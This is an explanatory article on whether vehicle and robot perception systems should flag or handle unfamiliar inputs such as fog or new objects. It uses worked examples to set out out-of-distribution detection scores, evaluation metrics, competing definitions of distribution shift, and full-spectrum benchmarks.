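# Should a perception system flag or handle inputs that only look different?

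## What it means to flag an input or to handle it

A perception system is the part of a vehicle or robot that estimates what is nearby from sensor readings, such as camera images or lidar returns (distance measurements made with laser pulses). It usually relies on a neural network that engineers have trained on labelled examples. Those examples never cover everything the machine will meet, so designers have to decide what the system should do when an input looks unlike them. The system can handle the input, which means it keeps using the network's prediction and relies on it to stay accurate. Or it can flag the input, which means it marks the input or the prediction as unreliable so that something other than normal operation can follow.

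Researchers call the second task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it counts as the kind of data the model was trained on, and OOD if it does not. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual motivation, which is that most models make a closed-world assumption that the inputs in use will come from the same source as the training data. That assumption fails on real roads, so a car that detects a scene unlike anything in its training should warn the driver and hand over control.

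Suppose engineers train a camera model to find pedestrians, using only images from clear days. The camera then films a pedestrian in fog. The model was built to find pedestrians, and only the appearance of this one is new (a covariate shift). Later a moose walks onto the road. No training image contained a moose, so the content itself is new (a semantic shift). Researchers broadly agree that a detector should flag the moose, but they disagree about the pedestrian in fog. In their survey, Yang and colleagues call the detection of covariate shift controversial.

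### What the model puts out, and why it can be confidently wrong

An image classifier takes in a picture and computes one number, called a logit, for each class it knows. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The class with the largest probability is the prediction.

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a position in the image, a class and a confidence, and treats everything outside the boxes as background. Unlike a classifier, it can fail by drawing no box around a pedestrian, which leaves no prediction whose confidence could look suspiciously low. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, note that researchers designed most OOD methods for classifiers and have proposed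 very few for object detectors. Most published results therefore come from an easier task than finding people in fog. A classifier is still the better case for showing how a score works, so the example here is one that receives a cropped image and chooses between pedestrian, cyclist and car.

This classifier has no way to answer "none of these". Shown the moose, it must divide a total probability of one among three wrong classes, and it rarely divides it evenly. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. They fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and on average it gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%. Probabilities were also high for ordinary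 mistakes. When their classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, got a test image wrong, it gave the wrong answer an average probability of 80%.

### Scores and thresholds

An OOD detector is usually an addition to such a model. It computes a number for each input, the OOD score, and compares it with a threshold. In the notation of Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, the detector flags input $x$ when $S(x) \geq \lambda$ and accepts it otherwise. (Some papers use scores that run the other way, with high values for familiar inputs. This changes nothing except the direction of the inequality.)

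The simplest OOD score, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, uses only the classifier's own output. It is one minus the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class, so a higher score marks a more suspicious input.

Suppose an image of a pedestrian on a clear day produces logits of 5, 1 and 0 for pedestrian, cyclist and car. Their exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 152.1, so the model gives "pedestrian" a probability of about 98% and the OOD score is 0.02. Suppose another image produces logits of 2, 1 and 0.5. The exponentials are 7.4, 2.7 and 1.6, the probabilities are 63%, 23% and 14%, and the OOD score is 0.37. With a threshold of 0.2, the detector accepts the clear-day image and flags the other.

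The flagged image could show the pedestrian in fog, whose faint outline gives the network less information, or it could show the moose. The score measures how undecided the classifier is but doesn't indicate why. It can also miss the moose. If the largest logit for the moose image were 4 instead of 2, with the other two unchanged, the top probability would be 93% and the score 0.07, well under the threshold.

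### Measuring a detector

To test a detector, researchers collect inputs and label each one "accept" or "flag". The detection rate is the share of inputs labeled "flag" that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of inputs labeled "accept" that it flags.

Suppose the "accept" group contains two clear-day pedestrians with scores of 0.02 and 0.10 and, for now, the pedestrian in fog with a score of 0.37. The "flag" group contains two pictures of moose with scores of 0.30 and 0.60. At a threshold of 0.2, the detector flags both moose, a detection rate of 100%, and raises one false alarm among the three acceptable inputs, a rate of 33%. At a threshold of 0.4, it raises no false alarms but misses one moose, and no threshold classifies all five inputs correctly because the pedestrian in fog scores higher than that moose.

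Since the two rates rise and fall together as the threshold moves, papers usually first report a number that does not depend on the threshold. This is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a random "flag" input gets a more suspicious score than a random "accept" input. Random scores give 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. In the toy example, the moose has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one moose and one pedestrian, so the AUROC is 83%.

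A badly overconfident model can still support a useful detector if its probabilities rank the inputs well, which is what the AUROC measures. The digit classifier of Hendrycks and Gimpel gave noise an average top probability of 91%, yet the AUROC for telling noise from real digits was 90%, because real digits tended to get even higher probabilities.

However, a good AUROC does not guarantee that a detector works well at the single threshold a vehicle has to use. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN, a refinement of the maximum softmax probability, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. They set the threshold so that the detector falsely flagged 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It then flagged about 96% of the images from one unfamiliar dataset, Tiny ImageNet, but only 49% of the images from another, a set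 of house numbers, even though its AUROC on the house numbers was 90%.

False-alarm rates also need to be converted to alarms over time before they mean much on a road. If a camera delivers 30 frames a second and the detector judges each frame by itself, a 5% false-alarm rate produces three false alarms every two seconds. Drivers wouldn't tolerate that many, and an automatic braking system shouldn't act on them.

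### The trouble with "false positive rate at 95%"

Along with the AUROC, most papers report the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR@95. This number is less useful than it could be because researchers disagree on which group is "positive".

| Group called "positive" | What the threshold holds fixed | What FPR@95 then measures |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 95% of "accept" inputs pass, so the false-alarm rate is 5% | The share of "flag" inputs that the detector misses |
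| OOD | The detection rate is 95% | The false-alarm rate |

One version counts missed moose and the other counts needless alarms. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers using each version and others that never state which they use. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) adds that papers cite one another but switch between the two without explanation. *OpenOOD* (2022) treats ID inputs as positive, while its successor by Zhang and colleagues treats OOD inputs as positive.

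The confusion has continued despite the warnings. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, declares OOD inputs positive but then describes FPR@95 as the false positive rate when 95% of the ID data is correctly classified. By that definition, every detector would score 5%, so the intended number is presumably the miss rate. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) again takes ID as positive. The AUROC doesn't depend on this choice, since swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate don't depend on it either, because each refers to what should happen to an input, whichever group an author calls positive.

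### Three questions about the pedestrian in fog

People often conflate three questions when they talk about "flagging" fog: whether the model should recognize the pedestrian, whether the rest of the system should receive a signal that conditions have changed, and whether the vehicle should behave differently, for instance by slowing down or handing control to the driver.

The answers can differ. A model might recognize a pedestrian only at 20 metres in fog, compared with 100 metres on a clear day. Its label is correct, but the car should still slow down because the next pedestrian will also come into view late. In a thin mist, a signal that visibility has dropped may be useful even if the car doesn't need to change speed. The car should brake for the moose whether or not any component can identify the animal.

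The same distinctions matter in a US investigation of FSD, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the federal road-safety regulator, covers nine crashes involving FSD, one of them fatal. In the crashes the regulator reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The system was therefore failing both to recognize objects and to detect that its view was poor, and fixing one failure would not automatically fix the other.

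The regulator's follow-up letter of July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asks about flagging and handling separately. It requests the maximum distances at which the system can detect an object and at which it can classify one, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It then asks which kinds of poor visibility the system can and cannot recognize, and how long recognition takes. It also asks in which of the recognized conditions FSD stays engaged, in which it hands over to the driver, and whether it brakes or steers as it does so.

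OOD benchmarks score one yes-or-no output per input, so whoever builds the benchmark has to compress all three questions into a single label, "accept" or "flag". The survey by Yang and colleagues defines OOD inputs as those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Whether a model can generalize to an input is testable, but only the people who deploy it can decide whether they want it to, and they may reasonably choose caution in a hospital and tolerance in a photo album.

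Researchers take three positions on which inputs a detector should flag. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count known classes as in-distribution even when their appearance changes, so a detector should accept a pedestrian in fog and the model should recognize the pedestrian. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, count some changes of appearance as out-of-distribution, such as ink marks on photographs of skin, because they degrade the model's performance. By that reasoning, a detector should flag fog when it degrades performance too. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, would judge a detector by whether it discards the deployed model's wrong predictions, whatever caused them.

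The system flags the invented pedestrian in fog because the input's score of 0.37 is above the threshold of 0.2. On the first view, this is a false alarm. On the second, it is a correct detection if fog degrades the model's performance. On the third, it is a false alarm because the model's top class, "pedestrian", was right. If the fog had made "cyclist" the top class, the flag would have been correct on this view.

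## Changed content and changed appearance: where the line runs

All three positions rely on a distinction between a pedestrian who looks different and an animal that is new. Researchers define this distinction in several incompatible ways, which classify some cases, such as dense fog, differently.

### The statistical definition

Statisticians describe a classification task by a joint distribution $P(X, Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. It splits into two factors, $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$. The factor $P(X)$ describes which inputs turn up and how often, and $P(Y \mid X)$ gives the probability of each label once the input is known. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), speak of dataset shift whenever the joint distribution in use differs from the one in training. Covariate shift is the special case in which only the inputs change ("covariate"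 is a statistician's word for an input variable):

$$P_{\text{test}}(X) \neq P_{\text{train}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{test}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X)$$

In the book's opening chapter, Amos Storkey gives the example of predicting lung cancer from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily but not the risk for a person with given habits, so a model that predicts the right risk for every habit needs no correction.

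Covariate shift in this sense causes trouble when the model is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. The line fits best where most of the training points lie and may be far off elsewhere. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed weighting each training example by the ratio $P_{\text{test}}(x)/P_{\text{train}}(x)$, which gives more weight to examples that resemble the new inputs. This only works if the training set contains such examples, so it can't help with fog if engineers collected no foggy images.

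Storkey uses a separate term, domain shift, for changes in measurement. He distinguishes an underlying quantity $x_0$, which nobody observes directly, from the observed input $x = f(x_0)$. Lighting or a new camera changes the map $f$. The label still depends on $x_0$ in the same way, but its relation to $x$ changes. For example, a grey pixel may come from a dark coat at noon or a white coat at dusk. Fog fits this description well because it changes the map from scene to image while the street and the people on it stay the same. Much of what OOD researchers call covariate shift would therefore be domain shift in Storkey's vocabulary.

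His remedy is to estimate the map and correct for it, for example by adjusting the brightness curve of a photograph taken in poor light. That can work as long as different scenes still produce different images, which they may not in dense fog.

### What dense fog does to the label

Suppose a camera watches one patch of road, and a pedestrian is there in 10% of its images. On clear days every pedestrian is visible and every empty patch looks plain grey, so the probability of a pedestrian given a plain grey image is zero. In dense fog, 80% of the pedestrians are invisible, and those images look plain grey too. Out of 1,000 images taken in fog, 900 show an empty patch and 80 contain a hidden pedestrian. All 980 look plain grey, so the probability of a pedestrian given a plain grey image rises to about 8%.

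The labels are still "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", but the same grey image that used to mean nobody was there now leaves an 8% chance that somebody is. $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed, so this is not covariate shift in the statistical sense.

It also can't be fixed by a better network. The best guess for a plain grey image is still "no pedestrian", and a classifier that makes this guess for every grey image misses 80 of the 100 pedestrians. Its accuracy is 92%, but accuracy is a poor measure when most images are empty. Mutual information measures how much the input reduces uncertainty about the label. On clear days the image supplies all of the 0.47 bits needed to determine whether a pedestrian is there, but in the fog it supplies about 0.07 bits, or 15% of that.

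One reasonable objection to this example is that fog rarely looks exactly like asphalt, so a network may be able to tell a foggy image from a clear one. In that case the foggy image never occurred in training, $P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X)$ is undefined there, and nobody can check whether it stayed the same. If we stipulate that a single $P(Y \mid X)$ covers all images, clear and foggy, then fog does count as covariate shift. But this doesn't restore the information about the pedestrian that the fog removed. The value for the foggy image is still 8%, and a model trained on clear days had no way to learn it.

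In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) says the most common mistake in this area is naming a shift without checking whether the part that is supposed to stay stable does. For example, calling fog a "covariate shift" suggests that the old relation between image and label still holds, which is roughly true in thin mist.

### What OOD researchers mean by it

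Most OOD research on images uses a looser rule. Zhang and colleagues count an image under covariate shift as in-distribution as long as its label is one of the trained classes, so a blurry photo of a dog is in-distribution if the model was trained on dogs. The rule doesn't require $P(Y \mid X)$ to stay the same. Images taken in thin mist also roughly meet the statistical definition, but those taken in dense fog meet only the looser rule.

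Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, start from the statistical definition of covariate shift and define semantic shift as the reverse, where $P(Y \mid X)$ changes and $P(X)$ stays the same. Taken literally, this definition excludes the moose, because $P(X)$ also changes when moose start walking onto the road and appearing in the camera's images. A shift that left $P(X)$ unchanged would be a change in naming, such as a new law reclassifying electric scooters as motor vehicles.

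Later in the paper they offer a better framing, which describes each scene by a set of attributes. Semantic attributes, $Y_S$, determine the category, and covariate attributes, $Y_C$, can vary without changing it. Semantic shift means $p_{\text{test}}(Y_S) \neq p_{\text{train}}(Y_S)$, and covariate shift means the same inequality for $Y_C$. In their example, a vehicle has learned to recognize cars by day, so a bicycle is a semantic shift and night is a covariate shift. At night the categories may be familiar, but performance could be expected to fall. They want a separate detector for each kind of shift. Because the two axes are separate, the framing can also describe a moose in fog, which is shifted on both. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no single framing is uniquely optimal.

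Two problems remain. The inequality for $Y_S$ holds whenever class frequencies change, so a sunny weekend with twice as many cyclists would count as a semantic shift even though no new class has appeared. The second problem matters more for fog, because the axes are independent in the scene but not in the image. Fog density is a covariate attribute, since no amount of fog turns a pedestrian into something else, but dense enough fog hides every visible trace of the semantic attributes. Someone who knows only that a shift lies on the covariate axis therefore can't tell whether the model has any chance of handling it.

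Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, avoid labels altogether and define the two shifts by spatial frequency. They pass an image $x$ through a filter $l$ that blurs it. The blurred image $x_L = l(x)$ holds broad shapes and brightness, and the remainder $x_H = x - l(x)$ holds edges, texture and noise. In a semantic shift, the distribution of $x_L$ changes while the detail that goes with a given $x_L$ stays about the same. In a covariate shift it is the other way round:

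$$P_{\text{test}}(x_L) \approx P_{\text{train}}(x_L), \qquad P_{\text{test}}(x_H \mid x_L) \neq P_{\text{train}}(x_H \mid x_L)$$

This is appealing because anyone can measure it without knowing what the image shows or which classifier will use it. It suits sensor noise, which adds fine grain but leaves the image's broad features unchanged.

This definition does not suit fog. Suppose fog replaces 70% of the light at every pixel with a uniform brightness of 200. A road of brightness 80 becomes $0.3 \times 80 + 0.7 \times 200 = 164$, and a pedestrian of brightness 40 becomes 152. The fine detail shrinks to 30% of its strength, as the definition of covariate shift would allow, but the broad brightness of the road also roughly doubles. The distribution of $x_L$ has changed, so this fog is neither a pure covariate shift nor a pure semantic one. Nightfall also changes $x_L$, by darkening the scene.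 Viviers and colleagues want their detector to respond to changes in all frequency bands, including contrast, which goes beyond what their definition covers. The definition also fails when fine detail determines the label, as it might with two species of bird that differ only in the pattern of their feathers.

They also separate two kinds of covariate shift by size. Domain covariate shift is a change of style, such as from photographs to sketches. Sensory covariate shift is a change within one style, caused by lighting, a different camera or a degraded sensor. They study the sensory kind because a model can fail silently under it, and because in some specialized imaging the shift may itself be a sign of a broken device.

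### Dogs in the snow

Zhang and colleagues noticed that OOD papers seldom define "out-of-distribution" formally, and they supplied a definition for *OpenOOD v1.5*. A distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution if, for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a region $R$ of input–label pairs such that

$$P_{\text{OOD}}(R) > \delta \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\text{ID}}(R) < \epsilon \ \text{ for every } \epsilon > 0$$

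A probability smaller than every positive number is zero, so the definition requires that practically all of the new data lie where the reference distribution has zero density. The paper's example is a picture of a car given to an animal classifier. A car paired with the label "car" has zero density in a dataset of animals.

Now take a reference distribution of dog and cat photographs in which snow never appears, and test it on dogs in the snow.

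1. The new distribution consists of photographs of dogs in snow, each with the label "dog".
2. Let $R$ contain every pair of a snowy dog photograph and the label "dog". The new distribution lies entirely inside $R$, so $P_{\text{OOD}}(R) = 1$, which is greater than any $\delta$.
3. The reference distribution has no pairs in $R$, so $P_{\text{ID}}(R) = 0$.
4. Both conditions hold, and the snowy dogs are OOD.

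By the rule that Zhang and colleagues apply to their benchmark, the same photographs are in-distribution, because "dog" is a trained class.

One could define the reference distribution as the wider population from which the training set came, instead of the training set itself. Snowy dogs are rare in that population but present. Suppose one dog photograph in 100,000 has snow in it. Then $P_{\text{ID}}(R)$ is small but not zero, so the snowy dogs are in-distribution. But a training set of 10,000 dog photographs drawn from that population would contain no snow about 90% of the time. Whether snowy dogs counted as in-distribution would then depend on a difference between zero and one in 100,000 that neither the model nor its engineers could detect. This definition is also hard to extend to images that researchers corrupt artificially, since the original population may have contained nothing like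 them.

Another option is to apply the definition to labels only. That gives the benchmark's answer for both the dog and the car, but it removes the input from the definition. It therefore also abandons Zhang and colleagues' reason for the definition, that a model can't make a prediction where its reference distribution has almost no density. By that reasoning, the model can't make a prediction for the snowy dog any more than for the car. A third option is to measure density over features that ignore snow, but then someone has to decide which features to ignore, which is the question the definition was supposed to answer.

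Another mismatch is that the definition applies to distributions, whereas a detector has to classify one image at a time. If half of the new photographs show dogs in snow and half show ordinary dogs, a region of zero reference probability can hold at most half of them. The condition therefore fails for $\delta = 0.6$, and the mixture is not OOD. The same snowy photograph would belong to an OOD distribution if all the other new photographs were snowy too.

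The written definition is in tension with the benchmark's rule. This does not make the benchmark's scores wrong, because Zhang and colleagues assign images to groups by class, not by estimating densities.

The definition does capture a problem that the class rule hides, which is that training data alone can't guarantee low error on inputs they don't cover. Zhao proves this with a simple impossibility result. Suppose two worlds are identical except that people call snowy dogs "dog" in one and something else in the other. If the training data include no snowy dogs, they are the same in both worlds, so a learner produces the same model in both, and in one of them it is wrong about every snowy dog. Applying the label "dog" in the snow therefore depends on a human assumption that snow has no bearing on what counts as a dog. That assumption is plainly correct, and networks often do recognize animals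 against new backgrounds, which is consistent with the result because it rules out only a guarantee.

(Readers who turn to Zhao's book should know that it uses "semantic shift" for a change in some hidden nuisance or mechanism while the task stays the same. In OOD research, that would usually count as covariate shift.)

### Hard cases

Five more inputs help test these definitions: a sketch of a dog, a pedestrian in a dragon costume, a photographed house number shown to a model trained on handwritten digits, a stop sign covered in snow, and a street seen through a lens half covered in mud. With the most obvious choice of classes, all five count as changed appearance under both the class rule and the framing by attributes. None fits clearly into either category under the frequency definition, because each alters broad shapes or brightness.

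The class rule depends on how the classes are defined. Zhang and colleagues count artistic renditions of known classes as in-distribution, which makes sense for a model that sorts pictures by subject. A car's perception system, however, has to detect animals on the road, so its "dog" class should exclude drawings, even if both systems use the same label. If it confidently detects a dog in a drawing on the side of a van, it has made a mistake.

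Whether the dragon costume changes content or only appearance also depends on the classes. If they are pedestrian, cyclist and car, clothing is a covariate attribute, and a person in the costume is a pedestrian with an unusual appearance. If one of the classes is "police officer directing traffic", clothing helps determine the category, so an unfamiliar uniform is a change in content. Photographs of house numbers show known classes in a new style for a model that reads the digits 0 to 9. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose classes are animals and vehicles, the same photographs show new classes, and Zhang and colleagues use them that way.

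The stop sign and the muddy lens are both cases of lost information, a problem that changing the classes can reduce but not always remove. A stop sign under snow can often still be recognized by its shape, because in many countries no other sign is an octagon. Snow on a speed limit sign may leave the round outline visible but hide the number, and several classes share that outline. The model could still answer correctly if its only classes were "sign" and "no sign", but neither it nor a person looking at the same image could tell 30 from 50 except by guessing.

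When mud covers part of the lens, the answer varies across a single image. A pedestrian on the clean side is as easy to recognize as before. For a pedestrian behind the mud, "pedestrian" is still a trained class and the true label, but the image contains almost no evidence for it. Calling the whole frame "covariate-shifted ID" would be correct by the class rule but of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust the frame.

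It seems better to ask two separate questions about an unfamiliar input: whether its true label is on the system's list of labels, and how much the sensor reading still reveals about that label. The first depends on what the designers wanted, and the second on the fog, snow or mud. A model can in principle learn to handle a changed appearance if the label is on the list and the information survives, but no amount of training on that sensor will recover lost information, even for a familiar class.

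### More than two kinds of shift

A finer classification is also useful because different changes call for different responses. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) mention removing noise, discarding the input and retraining the model as possible responses. They keep the statistical definition of covariate shift but place it inside OOD, next to new classes, which is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues do. They leave out label shift, in which only the frequencies of the classes change. Within each type, they treat every corruption or dataset as a separate family.

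For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the families are mirrored images, images with 20% of the pixels blacked out, images with small adversarial changes (computed to make a classifier err), butterflies, and handwritten digits. Whether mirroring changes the content again depends on the classes. Mirroring turns a left-turn arrow into a right-turn arrow, but a mirrored cat is still a cat, and it is debatable whether any system should flag it.

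Jaziri and colleagues found that existing OOD scores mostly can't tell such families apart. The maximum softmax probability separated ordinary CIFAR-10 images from shifted ones with an average AUROC of 83%, but a small network that received only this score identified the right family 38% of the time. The best of ten existing detectors reached 53%. When the training data was ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and five other families were tested, the ten detectors scored between 17% and 23%. Guessing among five equally common families would give 20%.

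They also prove that part of this is unavoidable, because many distributions of images can produce the same distribution of a single score, and no rule that uses only the score can tell them apart. The earlier score of 0.37, which fitted both the pedestrian in fog and the moose, is a small example.

The paper's own method, DISC, computes many numbers per image. It adds noise at several strengths, uses a generative model to clean the image up, and compares the noisy and cleaned versions by pixel error, structure, texture and other measures. DISC identified the right family 71% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 62% on ImageNet. Combining all ten existing scores also gave 71% on CIFAR-10, so the gain there seems to come from using several numbers rather than from DISC itself. On ImageNet, the combined scores reached only 34%, well below DISC. In each case, the network that identified the families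 had been trained on labelled examples of them, which a vehicle would not have for a kind of shift its engineers never anticipated.

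## The case for handling: full-spectrum detection

In most out-of-distribution (OOD) tests before 2022, the images a detector was supposed to accept all closely resembled the training images. Researchers either left out blurred, foggy or redrawn versions of known classes or labelled them as inputs to flag. In a 2022 paper, Yang and colleagues objected to both practices and proposed full-spectrum OOD detection, in which a detector has to flag new classes but accept known classes whose appearance has changed.

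### The argument

Their argument has four steps:

1. The main goal of machine learning is to generalize beyond the training distribution.
2. A change in appearance leaves the class as it was, so a dog in fog is still a dog.
3. When a detector rejects an image, a human has to take over the decision. Rejecting the foggy dog therefore wastes a correct answer.
4. Images of known classes under changed appearance belong in the accepted group.

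Few engineers would dispute the goal. The claim about class also holds, unless the fog is dense enough to hide the dog. The claim about waste is weaker, because it assumes the model's answer was correct.

The argument is most persuasive where the shift is permanent. Suppose a hospital buys a system that reads chest X-rays, and the system was trained on images from a different hospital's machines. If the detector flags images because they come from a new machine, it will flag every patient, and the system will be useless to the hospital. A car that meets fog on ten days a year can be cautious on those days and still be useful.

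Yang and colleagues also point out that if all the accepted images in a test share one style, a detector can get a high score by recognizing the style and ignoring the content. This is a problem whether or not the model is right in fog. On the older digit test, a score computed only from first-layer image statistics reached an AUROC of 99.8%. A detector that relies on style might well flag the pedestrian in fog and accept the moose on a clear day, so even someone who wants fog flagged should object to a test that gives it a high score.

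### Four groups and three benchmarks

Yang and colleagues sort test images into four groups to separate the two kinds of change. Training ID images come from the same source as the training set. Covariate-shifted ID images show the same classes with a changed appearance. Near-OOD and far-OOD images both show new classes, but the near-OOD ones are harder to tell from the ID images.

| Group | DIGITS | OBJECTS | COVID |
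|---|---|---|---|
| Training ID | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 photographs | Chest X-rays from an image bank in Valencia |
| Covariate-shifted ID | Photographed house numbers, scanned postal digits | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes | Chest X-rays from two other sources |
| Near-OOD | Letters, clothing | Photographs of other objects | CT scans, bone X-rays |
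| Far-OOD | Textures, objects, scenes | Digits, clothing, textures, corrupted photographs of other objects | Digits, textures, everyday photographs |

The COVID benchmark is the most realistic of the three and also the smallest. Its model classifies chest X-rays by whether they show COVID-19, and its covariate-shifted group contains only 375 images, all from infected patients. A model that labeled every image "infected" would get all 375 right, so this group can't be used to test whether the model still identifies healthy lungs in X-rays taken on a new machine.

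### The SEM score

Yang and colleagues also proposed a score for the new task, called SEM, meant to depend on an input's content but not its style. A high SEM value marks a familiar input, the reverse of the OOD scores above.

Let $x$ stand for the features that the network computes from an image in its last layers. Suppose these consist of a semantic part $x_s$, which captures content, and a non-semantic part $x_n$, which captures style. The ideal score would be $\log p(x_s)$, the log probability of the content, but nobody has a reliable way to isolate $x_s$. If content and style are independent, there is a way round this:

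$$p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log p(x_s) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

The right-hand side is the SEM score. To estimate $p(x)$, Yang and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clusters, to the last-layer features of the training images. For $p(x_n)$, they use the network's first layer, which turns an image into a stack of filtered copies. They take the mean and standard deviation of each copy, which discards information about position, and fit a second mixture to these numbers. An unusual style should lower both terms by about the same amount, so its effect cancels out.

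The weak point is the independence assumption. In general, $p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n \mid x_s)$, so what the subtraction really produces is

$$\log p(x) - \log p(x_n) = \log p(x_s) + \log \frac{p(x_n \mid x_s)}{p(x_n)}$$

The extra term is positive when a style is more common with this content than it is overall, and negative when it is less common. Suppose half of the training images show ships and half show trucks. Of the ships, 90% are on blue water and 10% are in a grey dry dock. Of the trucks, 10% have a blue background and 90% have a grey one. Half of all images then have blue backgrounds and half have grey. The content "ship" has probability 0.5 whatever the background, so an ideal score would treat all ships alike. But the ratio $p(x)/p(x_n)$ is $0.45/0.5 = 0.9$ for a ship on blue water and $0.05/0.5 = 0.1$ for a ship in a grey dock. SEM would therefore rate the ship in dock as much less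 familiar, even though a full-spectrum detector should accept this kind of image.

Content and style aren't independent in DIGITS either. A handwritten 8 uses more ink than a 1, so even the average brightness of the image is some evidence of which digit it shows.

Subtraction can also go wrong when the style is far from anything in training. Both mixtures then assign probabilities where they have no data, and SEM is the difference between two very large negative numbers. If the style term falls further than the feature term, SEM can score a strange image as familiar.

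### What happened to the old scores

On the older version of DIGITS, without shifted digits, the maximum softmax probability had a near-OOD AUROC of 96.06%. When Yang and colleagues added house numbers and postal digits to the accepted group, it fell to 36.12%. (The published 96.06% doesn't quite match the scores for the two near-OOD datasets, 88.77% and 99.44%, which average 94.1%. The drop is close to 60 points either way.)

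A result of 36% is well below chance because of the make-up of the accepted group. The AUROC averages over pairs of images, so a mixed group's score is the average of its parts' scores, weighted by size. The enlarged group contains 10,000 MNIST digits and 35,330 shifted ones. If every image counts equally and the MNIST part still scores about 95%, the shifted digits must score about 20%. This means the network rated a letter or a piece of clothing as less suspicious than a house number or a postal digit in about four comparisons out of five. That makes sense for a small network trained on white digits against a black background, because the letters share that style, unlike the house numbers.

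SEM did much better on two of the three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Near-OOD, maximum softmax | Near-OOD, SEM | Far-OOD, maximum softmax | Far-OOD, SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS | 36.1% | 88.5% | 54.9% | 69.7% |
| OBJECTS | 71.6% | 75.7% | 72.3% | 78.4% |
| COVID | 21.7% | 97.2% | 29.7% | 81.7% |

However, most of the near-OOD gain on DIGITS doesn't come from cancelling out style. Using $\log p(x)$ alone gave 87.3%, so the subtraction added about one point. It helped more on far-OOD images, where it raised the AUROC from 60.8% to 69.7%. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to separate the style statistics of ordinary images from those of artificially altered ones. Without fine-tuning, SEM scored 83.0% on near-OOD images and 56.7% on far-OOD images. The independence assumption therefore matters less to the main result than the derivation suggests.

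SEM's failures fit the worry about strange styles. In the COVID benchmark, its AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from chest X-rays was 52.5%, close to guessing, although the two look nothing alike. On the older digit test, it scored 77.3% on textures, compared with 99.3% for the maximum softmax probability. Yang and colleagues explain that SEM discards changes in style, which are often a good clue to a new class when the image is very different.

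### Full-spectrum detection at a larger scale

Digits and small photographs are easy to criticize as toy problems. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues brought the full-spectrum setting to ImageNet in *OpenOOD v1.5*. The classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, and the ordinary test set has 45,000 images. To these they added three covariate-shifted sets:

- ImageNet-C contributes 10,000 images with artificial corruptions, sampled evenly from 15 types at five levels of severity.
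- ImageNet-R contributes 30,000 renditions, such as cartoons, sketches and tattoos, of 200 of the classes.
- ImageNet-V2 contributes 10,000 new photographs of the original classes, which differ from the originals only because other people collected them later.

The images to flag are the same as in the standard test, so any change in the score comes from the accepted group. Fog is one of the 15 corruption types, so fewer than 700 of the 95,000 accepted images show it. Drawings and other renditions make up nearly a third of the accepted images. The benchmark is a reasonable test of tolerance to changed appearance in general, but it provides little evidence about how a system would handle camera images taken in bad weather.

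Most methods lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC. The maximum softmax probability fell from 76.02% to 60.79%. Counting every image equally, as before, gives it an AUROC of about 47% on the 50,000 shifted images alone. It therefore rated an image of a new class as more suspicious than a shifted image of a known class slightly less than half the time.

MOS had the smallest drop, from 72.85% to 66.17%. It sorts the classes into broader groups and uses both the groups and the classes to classify and detect. In the standard setting, MOS scored three points below the maximum softmax probability, so its advantage appears only when the test includes shifted images.

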